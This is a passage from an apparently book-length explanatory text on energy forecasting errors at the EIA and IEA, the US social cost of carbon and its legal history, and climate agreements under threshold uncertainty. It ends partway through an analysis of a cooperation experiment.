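Kaack and colleagues collected the agency's old projections, measured how wrong they were, and assumed that new ones would be wrong by similar amounts. For prices, they measured each error as the logarithm of the projection minus the logarithm of the actual value. On this scale, projections of twice and half the actual price are equally large errors, +0.69 and −0.69.

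Suppose an agency projects a price of 100 in ten years, and the errors in its past ten-year projections, measured in natural logarithms, have a standard deviation of 0.25. If the errors are normally distributed, about 90 per cent of them lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, or 0.41. Multiplying and dividing 100 by *e* to the power 0.41, or about 1.51, gives a 90 per cent range of about 66 to 151. If errors two years ahead have a standard deviation of 0.10, the range for a two-year projection of 100 is only 85 to 118.

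A company that needs a price of at least 80 to recover the cost of its terminal can now see that it has about a 19 per cent chance of losing money. If the agency had published only scenarios with prices from 90 to 115, the project would have looked safe.

Kaack and colleagues applied this to 18 quantities in the *Annual Energy Outlook*, including oil prices, coal production and electricity sales. They estimated the errors from data for 1985 to 2002, then tested the resulting ranges on the Outlooks of 2003 to 2014. They compared four methods:

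- a bell curve centred on the EIA's projection, with a width based on past errors
- a bell curve with a width based on how much the quantity itself had varied in the past
- the past errors exactly as they fell, including any tendency to be too high or too low
- the same past errors, shifted so that their middle value matched the EIA's projection

They scored each method with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the value will be *x* or less, and *y* is the actual value, the score is

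CRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**[*x* ≥ *y*])² d*x*,

where **1**[*x* ≥ *y*] is 0 for values of *x* below *y* and 1 from *y* upwards. Lower scores are better. If the forecast is a single number, the score is just the size of the error. These scores are for three invented forecasts:

| Forecast | Score if the actual value is 100 | Score if it is 130 |
|---|---|---|
| A single projection of 100 | 0 | 30 |
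| Three equally likely scenarios of 95, 100 and 105 | 1.1 | 27.8 |
| A bell curve around 100 with a standard deviation of 25 | 5.8 | 18.7 |

The wide bell curve scores worse when the projection is right and much better when the projection is badly wrong. A forecaster therefore gains from the wide curve only if large errors are fairly common.

For each of the 18 quantities, the best of the four methods did significantly better than the EIA's own scenarios. The bell curve based on past errors was the best method for 9 quantities and the best or second best for 14. On average, only 14 per cent of the actual values fell between the EIA's highest and lowest scenarios. The width of this range also varied a lot from year to year, and it tended to be greater when the EIA published more scenarios.

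For 10 of the 18 quantities, simply assuming no change gave a better forecast than the EIA's reference case. Kaack and colleagues attribute this partly to the period, since American electricity sales, for example, had almost stopped growing. They also found that correcting the projections for the EIA's past bias usually made them worse. After years of projecting too high, the agency switched to projecting too low often enough that users could not simply adjust for the bias.

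The future of the American gas market is a single case, like the decision facing Knight's manufacturer, but the method lets an analyst tabulate the errors of many past forecasts, as an insurer tabulates losses. This works only if future errors resemble past ones, and Kaack and colleagues say nobody can be sure they will. They had only about 30 Outlooks, and a bell curve may understate the chance of extreme errors. Their 18 quantities did not include solar or wind power, for which forecasters have the shortest record and perhaps the greatest need for a range.

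### What the IEA got right and wrong

The main study of the IEA's record is *Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?* (2025), by Gabriel Lopez and co-authors at LUT University in Finland. It compares the *World Energy Outlooks* of 1993 to 2022 with what happened. According to their own summary in pv magazine, a solar industry publication, the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but those of solar power were far too low. Even in the most ambitious scenario of the 2022 edition, annual solar installations peak at 657 gigawatts in 2040, while the world installed about 593 gigawatts in 2024 alone.

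Political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. reviewed the same data in *Hits and Misses* (2025) and adds that nuclear power fell short of every normative scenario the IEA had published since 2010. The exploratory scenarios from 2006 to 2008 also performed poorly on coal. They showed an enormous increase in coal-fired electricity, which the agency had cut substantially by 2010.

The success in forecasting total demand is less impressive than it sounds, because when growth is slow, even a large proportional error in the growth rate has a small effect on the forecast. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) reports average growth of 2.6 per cent a year for world energy demand between 1965 and 2013, and 42.5 per cent a year for solar energy between 1983 and 2013. A forecaster who assumed half the true growth rate would be 12 per cent too low on demand after ten years, and too low by a factor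 of five on solar.

The IEA's forecasts were much too low, but simply extending the trend would have given a forecast that was much too high. The same paper did this as an illustration, and its projection had solar reaching 20 per cent of the world's energy use in 2027. Solar supplied roughly 7 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy that consumers use.

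### Why the errors lasted

The IEA underestimated the growth of solar power for many years, even as the evidence against its projections grew. This is partly because of how energy models work. Solar panels get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them, so a low estimate of sales produces a high estimate of cost, which then seems to justify the low estimate of sales.

Suppose the cost falls by 20 per cent each time total capacity doubles, and that the world has 100 units of capacity and adds 30 this year. If the world adds 30 units every year, it has 400 after ten years, and the cost has fallen to 64 per cent of its starting level. If the additions grow by 30 per cent a year, the world has nearly 1,400 units after ten years, and the cost has fallen to 43 per cent of its starting level.

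The Energy Watch Group, a German-led network of critics, complained in 2015 that the IEA's central scenario showed annual additions of renewable capacity levelling off. According to pv magazine (2015), the group also found that solar had already reached the costs the IEA expected for 2025 to 2040. Lopez and co-authors point to other gaps in the IEA's model. It appears to include large batteries owned by utilities but not those in homes and cars, which makes it harder to fit in much solar power. Their diagnosis relies partly on their own rival model, which has about four times as much solar capacity in 2050 as the IEA's highest figure. Their comparison of old projections with actual figures does not depend on that model.

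The convention of assuming only existing policy also lowered the projections. It spares an agency from guessing what parliaments will do and lets a government see where its present laws are leading. But when many countries keep adding support for the same technology, projections that leave out future support will be too low each time, even if the model is otherwise perfect.

Institutional caution is harder to prove. Sven Teske, in a review of two decades of Outlooks for the University of Technology Sydney, found signs of a consistent bias towards futures that would disrupt the fossil fuel industry as little as possible. He notes that the Outlook left out offshore wind until it already supplied a significant amount of electricity, while the scenarios included too much nuclear power and carbon capture. The quick retreat on coal after 2008 fits this explanation less well. Perhaps the analysts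 trusted large plants of a familiar kind and distrusted a growth rate that no major energy source had sustained before. Either motive would have produced much the same numbers, so we can't determine which was at work from the old projections alone.

Part of the error came from an out-of-date cost, which better staff work would have corrected. But nobody in 2005 could have known how fast solar power would grow, and the agency could only have reflected that uncertainty by publishing a much wider range of forecasts.

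### Are scenarios forecasts?

The agencies reply that critics are wrong to judge their projections as forecasts. The IEA states in its 2025 Outlook that it presents "multiple scenarios, none of which is a forecast". On this view, a projection describes what would follow if certain policies were in force, so it has not failed if a government passes a new law and those conditions no longer hold. Pielke, who has some sympathy with this argument, recalls that researchers at RAND chose the word "scenario" in the 1960s so that nobody would take the exercise too seriously.

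The reply is reasonable for nuclear power, since the normative scenarios described a way to meet a climate goal and the world did not follow it. It is much less convincing for solar, because the world built more solar capacity than those scenarios included, even though they assumed much stronger climate policies than governments adopted. The reply also doesn't apply to the cost figures, which were wrong about costs at the time.

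The agencies sometimes treat their scenarios as more than hypotheses. The EIA uses its reference case as a best estimate when it calculates its own past errors. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2024* describes the Stated Policies Scenario as giving a sense of the energy sector's "direction of travel". This encourages readers to treat the scenarios as predictions. In an interview published by Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, the host said he had always thought of the baseline as the "closest approximation to where the world may be headed". When the 2025 Outlook came out, RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis* reported that many people were asking which scenario was most likely.

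People ask how likely each IEA scenario is because they have decisions to make. If the IEA's modellers decline to say, people who know less about the model will estimate the likelihoods instead.

A ministry could look for a robust policy without those probabilities, but it would need scenarios that cover most of what might happen. The EIA's scenarios were far too narrow for that.

### The return of the Current Policies Scenario

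The IEA has since widened its range, though not because it measured its past errors. Until 2020 the Outlook included a Current Policies Scenario, which counts only measures already in force or in law. The agency then dropped it, saying such a path was "difficult to imagine" in the circumstances, but brought it back in 2025. Evans and Nam (2025), in *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030*, written for the climate news site Carbon Brief, attribute the return to heavy pressure from the United States, which provides 14 per cent of the agency's budget. American officials had complained that projections of an early peak in oil demand discouraged investment in fossil fuels. But New Energy World quotes Fatih Birol, the agency's director, as saying that policymakers needed more scenarios because governments' policies now diverged so much.

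In the 2025 edition, oil demand levels off at about 102 million barrels a day around 2030 under stated policies. Under current policies it keeps growing, to 113 million in 2050. Warming by 2100 is 2.5°C in the first case and 2.9°C in the second.

NCEA, an American energy think tank, welcomed the Current Policies Scenario as a return to realism. It had complained that the IEA's earlier "forecasts" all assumed that countries would meet their energy transition goals, but the Stated Policies Scenario does not assume this. The IEA warns against reading the Current Policies Scenario as "business as usual", because business as usual in a fast-changing industry means more change. For the scenario, its analysts had to assume that many governments would drop their plans and that new technologies would meet stronger obstacles. Annual additions of solar capacity in the power sector, for instance, stay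 at about 540 gigawatts until 2035, the same kind of flat projection that critics had objected to ten years earlier.

RFF's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) compares projections from several agencies and companies. Coal power falls less by 2050 in the Current Policies Scenario than in any of the others, by 21 per cent against a median of 48 per cent. The scenario could still be right, because forecasters who agree with one another can all be mistaken, as they were about solar. A range of forecasts is more useful if it includes an unpopular possibility, but a funder's complaint is a poor basis for choosing which one to add.

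The 2026 Outlook, published in November, kept the same main scenarios. By then, war in the Middle East had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. The IEA had warned in 2024 that the risk of disruption was high, but a year later it described a large surplus of oil. Birol told Reuters that the energy world would "never be the same again" (*Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*, carried by The Jerusalem Post).

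The IEA's main scenarios changed little from the previous year despite the energy shock, according to Evans (2026) in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*. The agency modelled the shock's possible consequences in a new Additional Response Case, in which governments move faster to electric vehicles and other substitutes for imported fuel. In that case, oil demand in 2035 is 97 million barrels a day, compared with just over 101 million under stated policies. The IEA gives no probability for either scenario.

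## Putting a price on climate damage in US regulation

When a US agency proposes a rule that will raise the price of cars or electricity, it normally has to compare the rule's costs and benefits in dollars. The main benefit of a climate rule is the damage it prevents, much of it after 2100 and outside the United States. Agencies valued that benefit using the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They had used such estimates since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The calculation requires forecasts of energy use like those of the EIA and the IEA, but extended to 2300 and with probabilities.

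### How economists calculate it

The social cost of carbon for a tonne emitted in year *t* is

SCC(*t*) = Σ [*D*(*s*, with the extra tonne) − *D*(*s*, without it)] / (1 + *r*)^(*s* − *t*),

where *D* is the expected damage in year *s*, *r* is the discount rate, and the sum runs over every year from *t* to the end of the forecast. Economists work out the damage with a chain of models. They project population, economic growth and emissions, and a climate model converts the emissions into temperatures and sea levels. A damage function then converts those into lost income, deaths and flooded property, all expressed in dollars. They run the whole chain twice, once with some extra carbon dioxide, and discount the difference.

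A working group from several federal agencies produced the first joint estimate in 2010. It used three existing models of the economy and the climate, DICE, FUND and PAGE. The group ran each model 10,000 times under each of five projections of growth and emissions, drawing random values for climate sensitivity and other uncertain quantities each time. The official figure for each discount rate was the average of the resulting 150,000 estimates.

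An average doesn't show how widely the possible damages vary. Kevin Rennert and colleagues, who built one of the newer models, published a central estimate of $185 a tonne in 2022, with a 90 per cent range from $44 to $413. Even that range covers only the uncertainties they could describe with probabilities.

### Discounting

The discount rate converts future damage into present money. At a rate of *r*, $1,000 of damage in 100 years is valued today at $1,000/(1 + *r*)^100, which is about $138 at 2 per cent, $52 at 3 per cent and $1.15 at 7 per cent. A government using the 7 per cent rate would therefore not spend even $2 now to prevent that damage.

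Economists often calculate the discount rate with the Ramsey formula, *r* = *ρ* + *ηg*. The term *ρ* is the rate at which well-being counts for less merely because it comes later, *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer, and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government set *ρ* at 0.1 per cent, *η* at 1 and *g* at 1.3 per cent, for a rate of 1.4 per cent. William Nordhaus, the American economist who built DICE, used values close to 1.5 per cent, 2 and 2 per cent, for a rate of 5.5 per cent. The $1,000 loss is worth $249 today at Stern's rate and about $5 at Nordhaus's.

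Much of that gap comes from an ethical disagreement. Stern thought a government had no good reason to care less about people because they are born later, whereas Nordhaus wanted a discount rate consistent with what people earn on their savings. Research can inform the second approach, since bond yields are public, but it can't show that a government should value the welfare of future generations the way investors value their own future income.

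Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, showed in 1998 that uncertainty about the right discount rate increases the weight given to the distant future. Suppose that 2 per cent and 7 per cent are equally likely to be right. Damage of $1,000 a century from now is worth $138 today at 2 per cent and $1.15 at 7 per cent. The average is about $70, equivalent to a single rate of 2.7 per cent. The midpoint of the two rates, 4.5 per cent, would give only $12. Over 200 years the equivalent rate falls to about 2.3 per cent, because the 7 per cent case contributes almost nothing to the average.

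### The official values since 2010

The figures below are for a tonne emitted in 2020, in roughly 2020 prices. The working group's original headline figure of $21 was for a tonne emitted in 2010, in 2007 prices.

| Year | Central value | Discount rate | Damage counted | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $32 | 3% | Worldwide | First joint estimate |
| 2013 | $51 | 3% | Worldwide | New versions of the three models |
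| 2017 | About $7 or $1 | 3% or 7% | United States only | New president |
| 2021 | $51 | 3% | Worldwide | New president |
| 2023 | $190 | 2% | Worldwide | New models and a lower discount rate |
| 2025 | None | – | – | New president |

The 2013 increase came from the modellers' research, which they had revised partly to treat sea-level rise more fully. The working group kept its other choices the same.

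The estimate fell in 2017 without any new climate research. The first Trump administration kept the same models but told agencies to count mainly damage inside the United States, which cut the estimate to about a seventh. Using a discount rate of 7 per cent instead of 3 per cent cut it by a similar factor again. Counting only domestic damage is defensible, since American taxpayers bear the cost of American rules. But each of the ten countries in the earlier emissions example reasons the same way, and they all end up worse off.

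The $190 figure that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted in 2023 reflects both new science and a lower discount rate. Comparing values published at other rates gives an estimate of each effect. At 2.5 per cent, the 2021 models gave $76 and the 2023 models gave $120, so the new science multiplied the figure by about 1.6. Moving from 3 per cent to 2.5 per cent with the 2021 models multiplied it by 1.5, and moving from 2.5 per cent to 2 per cent with the 2023 models multiplied it by 1.6. Together, the two rate changes multiplied the figure by about 2.4, so the lower rate raised it more than the new science did. This split is approximate because the 2023 method also lets the rate vary with economic growth.

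EPA had evidence for the lower discount rate. The White House had derived the 3 per cent rate in 2003 from past returns on government bonds, and those returns had since fallen. The 7 per cent rate came from the return on private capital, which is a poor basis for discounting if the damage mostly reduces what people can consume.

Three of the five changes followed a change of president. The government's goals changed along with its plans, whereas in Kydland and Prescott's time inconsistency the goals stay the same. A company planning a power station to run for forty years could reasonably have ignored whichever value was in force.

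#### Present policy

The federal government has had no official value for climate damage since January 2025, when President Trump signed an order, "Unleashing American Energy", that disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. In May 2025, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies how to apply the order. He wrote in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) that the occasions for putting a dollar value on emissions would be "few to none". Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* that the guidance revoked the $190 value.

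Where a statute requires agencies to consider greenhouse gases, they must do only the minimum it requires and generally count only domestic effects. If an appeals court has required them to estimate the quantity of emissions, they should still not put a dollar value on them. Clark also told agencies that lose on this point to ask the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", the practice of declining to follow an appeals court's ruling in other cases.

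Clark justified all this by saying that the uncertainties are "too great" and that a dollar figure would mislead the public. His list includes future economic growth, population, technology and the right discount rate, which defenders of the estimate would also call uncertain. But it also includes whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, which is among the most settled questions in climate science.

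### The dismal theorem

A deeper problem is that the worst possible futures can dominate an average over all of them, in which case the average is not useful. Weitzman proved in "On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change" (2009) that this happens under certain assumptions, and called the result the dismal theorem.

Let *C* be future consumption as a fraction of today's. Weitzman assumed that an extra unit of consumption is worth *C*^(−*η*) to people in that future, where *η* is the same number as in the Ramsey formula. If *η* is 2, people who have lost nine tenths of their consumption value an extra unit 100 times as much as people do today. The amount that people today should give up to provide one certain extra unit in the future is then

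*M* = *β* · E[*C*^(−*η*)] = *β* ∫ e^(−*ηy*) *f*(*y*) d*y*,

where *y* is the natural logarithm of *C*, *f* is its probability density, and *β* allows for impatience. As *y* falls towards minus infinity, consumption falls towards zero and e^(−*ηy*) grows exponentially. For the integral to stay finite, the probability of those outcomes has to shrink even faster.

A bell curve shrinks fast enough to keep *M* finite. If *y* is normally distributed with a known mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, then *M* is *β* times e^(−*ημ* + *η*²*σ*²/2). But nobody knows *σ* for a climate that humans have never experienced. Anyone estimating it from limited data must average over all the values it might have, including very large ones. With the prior beliefs Weitzman assumed, this average has a fat tail, which shrinks only as a power of *y*. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the integral is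 infinite. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data makes the integral finite.

This invented example uses *η* = 2 and a series of disasters, each of which would leave people with a tenth of what the previous one would.

| Consumption left | Value of an extra unit | Thin tail: probability | Thin tail: contribution | Fat tail: probability | Fat tail: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
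| 1/10 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.2 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 1 in 2.5 million | 0.4 |
| 1/10,000 | 100 million | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.0001 | 1 in 125 million | 0.8 |

In the thin-tailed case, each disaster is a thousand times less likely than the one before, and the contributions add up to about 0.11 however far the table continues. In the fat-tailed case, each disaster is only fifty times less likely than the one before, so the contributions double at every step and their sum grows without limit. The probabilities in Weitzman's theorem fall even more slowly.

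The theorem therefore holds only if the tail is fat, the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, and consumption has no floor above zero. Weitzman's proof starts with a floor and shows that *M* grows without bound as the floor drops to zero.

#### Nordhaus's objections

Nordhaus replied in "An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem" (2009) that these conditions are too special to support a general conclusion. He first attacked the assumption that losing all consumption is infinitely bad, which implies that a society should spend almost any amount to remove a minute chance of it. People don't behave like this. They accept a small risk of death when they drive to work, and their governments spend only modest sums on tracking asteroids.

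Nordhaus also doubted that the tail is as fat as the proof requires. The earth holds a finite amount of carbon, so temperatures cannot rise without limit, and a fat-tailed distribution for temperature does not by itself imply one for consumption. When he ran DICE with extreme assumptions, he found that economic catastrophe required very high climate sensitivity, damage that rises very steeply with temperature, and governments that fail to respond. The worst outcomes become much less likely if people can see a disaster coming and cut emissions in time.

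Nordhaus's objection about infinite value is a strong one, because a world with a ten-thousandth of today's consumption would have no people in it.

Weitzman accepted that the true figure is not infinite. He argued that any floor makes the result finite, but the result then depends on where the analyst puts the floor. Stopping the fat-tailed column after two rows gives a total of 0.3, and stopping after four gives 1.5. There are no data to establish which stopping point is right. In the thin-tailed column, the choice hardly changes the total.

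Climate scientists have since narrowed their estimates of how much doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world. Based on the studies of his time, Weitzman used a chance of about 5 per cent that the warming would exceed 7°C. In 2021 the IPCC put the very likely range at 2 to 5°C. That makes the extreme cases less pressing, but how much damage 5°C would do is still uncertain. The argument also applies to other dangers, and Weitzman's list included asteroids, pandemics and "runaway computer systems". A government cannot spend without limit on all of them, so it still has to compare their probabilities.

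### An illusion of knowledge?

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued in "Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?" (2013) that the models behind the social cost of carbon give a false impression of knowledge and precision. He mainly criticised the damage function. He wrote that modellers had little theory or data to go on, so they chose a convenient formula and picked parameters that gave plausible results.

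Two formulas that Weitzman compared show how much this matters. With warming of *T* degrees, the first, which follows Nordhaus, makes the share of output lost

1 − 1/(1 + (*T*/20.46)²).

The second formula adds the term (*T*/6.081)^6.754 inside the outer brackets. At 1.5°C, close to the present level of warming, the formulas give losses of 0.53 and 0.54 per cent, a difference too small to detect by measuring today's economy. At 3°C they give 2.1 and 2.9 per cent, and at 6°C they give 8 and 50 per cent.

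EPA's 2023 estimate addressed part of this criticism. Two of its three damage models drew on large bodies of newer research, such as studies of how deaths vary with temperature in many countries. Those studies still rely on data from temperatures people have lived through, so extrapolating to 6°C of warming remains a guess.

Clark's complaint that dollar figures mislead the public resembles Pindyck's, but Pindyck drew a different conclusion. He supported a carbon tax, and in 2019 he published an alternative estimate, for which he asked experts how likely extreme economic losses were. Their answers generally implied a cost above $200 a tonne, or $80 to $100 when he removed outliers and kept only the most confident experts.

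Defenders of the official estimate reply that refusing to choose a number amounts to choosing zero. Suppose a rule costs $3 billion, brings $1 billion in non-climate benefits and prevents 50 million tonnes of emissions. At $51 a tonne, the climate benefit is $2.55 billion and the rule passes. If the agency leaves the emissions out, the rule fails by $2 billion, as it would if they did no harm. A federal appeals court accepted this reasoning in 2007, when it rejected fuel-economy standards that had been set without assigning any value to cutting carbon. The judges noted that experts disagreed about the value but that it was "certainly not zero". Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped create the official estimate, told the *New York Times* that without it "feelings, not facts" would guide policy (Friedman 2025, *What's the Cost to Society of Pollution?*).

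The reply is right about a cost-benefit total, but an agency has other options. In the example, it could report that the rule is worthwhile if a tonne of emissions does more than $40 of damage, and leave a minister to defend a judgement about whether it does. The White House's 2003 guidance recommends this kind of threshold analysis for benefits that are hard to measure, and Clark told agencies to follow that guidance in the few cases where they still put a value on emissions. Since 2009, British officials have instead valued carbon at the cost of meeting the country's emissions targets, about £245 a tonne for 2021. This leaves the judgement about climate damage to whoever sets the targets.

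### Who may decide

The social cost of carbon helps an agency judge how strict a rule should be, but its authority to make the rule depends on the Clean Air Act, which Congress passed in 1970 with smog mainly in mind. Section 202(a) requires EPA to limit any air pollutant from new vehicles if it judges that the pollutant contributes to pollution which may "reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". This standard allows for uncertainty and does not require a dollar figure.

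In 2003 EPA refused to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. It argued that the Clean Air Act did not cover global climate change and that regulation would be unwise anyway while the science was still developing. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). It found that greenhouse gases were well within the Act's definition of an air pollutant (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, *Eliminating the Foundation*, 2026). EPA could decline to act only if it found that they did not contribute to climate change, or gave a reasonable explanation of why it could not decide. Uncertainty would be a sufficient reason only if it was so profound that EPA could not reach a reasoned judgement.

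The majority's view of institutions was close to Lindblom's. The justices wrote that agencies do not usually solve massive problems at once, but "whittle away at them over time". They also thought Congress had used broad language on purpose, so that new science would not make the Act obsolete. The drafters of the 1986 email law had used narrow language instead.

EPA concluded in its December 2009 endangerment finding that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare and that new vehicles contribute to the danger. It set standards for cars in 2010 and later made similar findings for power plants and for oil and gas.

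#### The limit set in 2022

Power plants proved harder to regulate. In its 2015 Clean Power Plan, EPA set limits that assumed utilities would shift generation from coal to gas and renewables. The Supreme Court suspended the plan before it took effect and ruled six to three against its approach in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress, and the majority found none. The ruling did not bar every federal limit on power plants' greenhouse gases (Johansson 2026, *GHG Standards Repeal*).

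The case involved both senses of competence. The majority thought Congress would not have let an agency with expertise in pollution control decide the national mix of electricity sources. Justice Elena Kagan replied in her dissent that the Court had taken the decision for itself, though it knew less about climate policy than either Congress or EPA. Komesar's question also applies to the majority, because Congress had been the alternative for decades. The House passed a national limit on emissions in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it.

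#### The repeal of the endangerment finding

EPA repealed the 2009 finding in February 2026, along with every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. In its August 2025 proposal, EPA had also argued that the science was too uncertain, relying on a report by five scientists chosen by the Department of Energy. A federal court later ruled that the department had broken the law requiring advisory committees to be open and balanced, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. EPA left the scientific argument out of the final rule.

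EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) argues that section 202(a) covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, and that the major questions doctrine confirms this. It adds that regulation would be futile because even eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would change temperatures and sea levels by less than the measurement error.

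Kranz and colleagues object that the Supreme Court considered and rejected much of this in 2007, when it said that American vehicles make a meaningful contribution "judged by any standard". EPA raises a fair concern about where its authority would stop, since a broad reading of the Act might cover even water vapour. The futility argument is weaker. The 2009 finding put American vehicles at 4.3 per cent of the world's emissions. If all emissions came from 23 sources of about that size, the same argument could be used to excuse each of them.

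EPA estimated in 2024 that its newest standards for cars and vans would prevent about 7.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions by 2055. By the IPCC's rule of thumb, that would avoid roughly three thousandths of a degree of warming, which is too small to detect. At $51 a tonne, the avoided emissions are still worth about $370 billion, before adjusting for when they would occur. The social cost of carbon was meant to make such effects visible, but agencies may no longer use it for that.

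Health and environmental groups, young people, an electric-vehicle trade association and a coalition led by Massachusetts have challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 5 October 2026 the court refused to suspend the repeal while the case continues, and refused to pause the case while EPA reviewed requests to reconsider the repeal. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*, the court gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their written arguments. By early December it had not ruled on whether the repeal is lawful.

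In September 2026 EPA also repealed most of its 2024 limits on power plants and proposed to withdraw the endangerment finding for that sector. States, cities and advocacy groups have sued over the repeal. Drugmand (2026) reports in *Youth Launch New Legal Challenge Against Trump's EPA* that 21 children and young adults have also sued, with a deliberately narrow petition. Most of them had taken part in an earlier case against three of the president's energy orders. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of that case in June, partly because the remedy would have required "extensive judicial supervision" of energy policy, which judges lack the staff and mandate to provide.

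EPA's legal grounds for the repeal affect what later administrations can do. If EPA had based the repeal on science, a new administration could have answered it with a new scientific finding. If the courts accept that the Act never gave EPA the power to regulate greenhouse gases, the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program expects that future administrations will be unable to regulate them under the Act, and only Congress could restore the power. The ruling would then bind later administrations in a way that a policy change cannot.

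Such a victory might also expose companies to lawsuits. In 2011 the Supreme Court blocked federal nuisance claims against power companies over their emissions because Congress had given EPA the authority to regulate them. If EPA lacks that authority, the reason for blocking the claims disappears, and a court that awarded damages would have to make its own estimate of what the emissions had cost.

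## Climate agreements and an unknown danger threshold

No court or agency can order every country to cut its emissions, so governments must agree on cuts among themselves. In 1992 they adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which aims to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. They have since tried to express the danger as a temperature, first 2°C of warming and then 1.5°C. Scientists agree that parts of the climate, such as the polar ice sheets, could change abruptly once warming passes some point, but they can't say where that point is. Economists and psychologists have used laboratory games to test whether people still cooperate to avoid a disaster when they don't know how much effort will prevent it.

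### How the Paris Agreement works

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments set a goal of holding warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. The agreement lets each country choose its own target for cutting emissions. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol had set numerical timetables for certain countries, and governments changed the approach when that did not work, as *Opening Up the Climate Policy Envelope* in Issues in Science and Technology recounts.

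Every five years, each country submits a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, which should go further than its last one. It also reports on its emissions and progress every two years, and outside experts review the report. Between rounds of pledges, the countries assess their collective progress in a "global stocktake", the first of which ended in 2023.

Under the agreement, a country must submit a pledge and adopt measures aimed at meeting it, but missing the pledge breaks no rule. The compliance committee can advise a country but not punish it. In the earlier example of ten countries, a treaty like this would not change the cost or benefit of each cut, and would add only the embarrassment of a poor report.

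### The gap between pledges and the goal

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the pledges with the temperature goal each year. Its October 2026 report concluded that countries can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C. On the best remaining path, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. The percentages below come from the report's summary, as reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), and from *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026) by IIASA, a research institute that contributed to the report.

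| | Cut in world emissions by 2035, from 2025 |
|---|---|
| If countries carry out their pledges in full | 11–15% |
| To have a 66% chance of staying below 2°C | 24% |
| To return to 1.5°C by 2100, with a chance of about 50% | 45% |

UNEP expects warming of 2.6°C this century if countries keep their pledges and continue with similar efforts, and 2.8°C under current policies. A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) projected 2.3 to 2.5°C if pledges were fulfilled. According to IIASA, the projections got worse because of changes in the agreement's membership and revised estimates of past emissions, and the new pledges made a negligible difference.

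UNEP now says that emissions under the pledges for 2035 would exceed the 1.5°C path by 16 billion tonnes, compared with annual emissions of about 58 billion. Measured against the path in the previous year's report, the gap would have been 25 billion. Most of the apparent improvement comes from replacing that path, which countries had already missed, with one that allows more warming.

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Its first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and it rejoined three months later under a new president. The second took effect on 27 January 2026, and its exit from the 1992 convention is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). UNEP estimated in 2025 that the second withdrawal would add about 0.1°C to projected warming. Other governments setting pledges for 2035 therefore have to guess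 who will win American elections as well as how the climate will respond.

### Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment

If countries knew exactly how much warming would bring disaster, fear might be enough to make them keep an agreement. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in "Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points" (2014). Hurlstone, White and Newell describe and extend the experiment in "Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change" (2025).

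Barrett and Dannenberg put people in groups of ten and gave each player €31. Each player could spend €11 of this on poker chips that stood for cuts in emissions, buying up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip anyone bought paid each player €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15.

Each player first proposed a target for the group and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding. The players then bought their chips in a single round. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it was equally likely to be any value in a range around 150. Ten groups played each version.

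When the players knew the threshold, 80 per cent of groups avoided the loss. The share fell to 40 per cent when they knew only that the threshold lay between 145 and 155. Every group failed when the range was 140 to 160, 135 to 165 or 100 to 200.

#### Why the range matters

The cheap chips could bring a group only to 100, so any group that wanted to reach the threshold had to buy expensive ones. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width *W*, and the group's total is already inside that range. One more chip then reduces the chance of disaster by 1/*W*, which reduces each player's expected loss by €15/*W*. The buyer pays €1 and gets €0.05 back, so a player who cares only about money gains from buying the chip if

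15/*W* + 0.05 > 1, or *W* < 15/0.95 ≈ 15.8.

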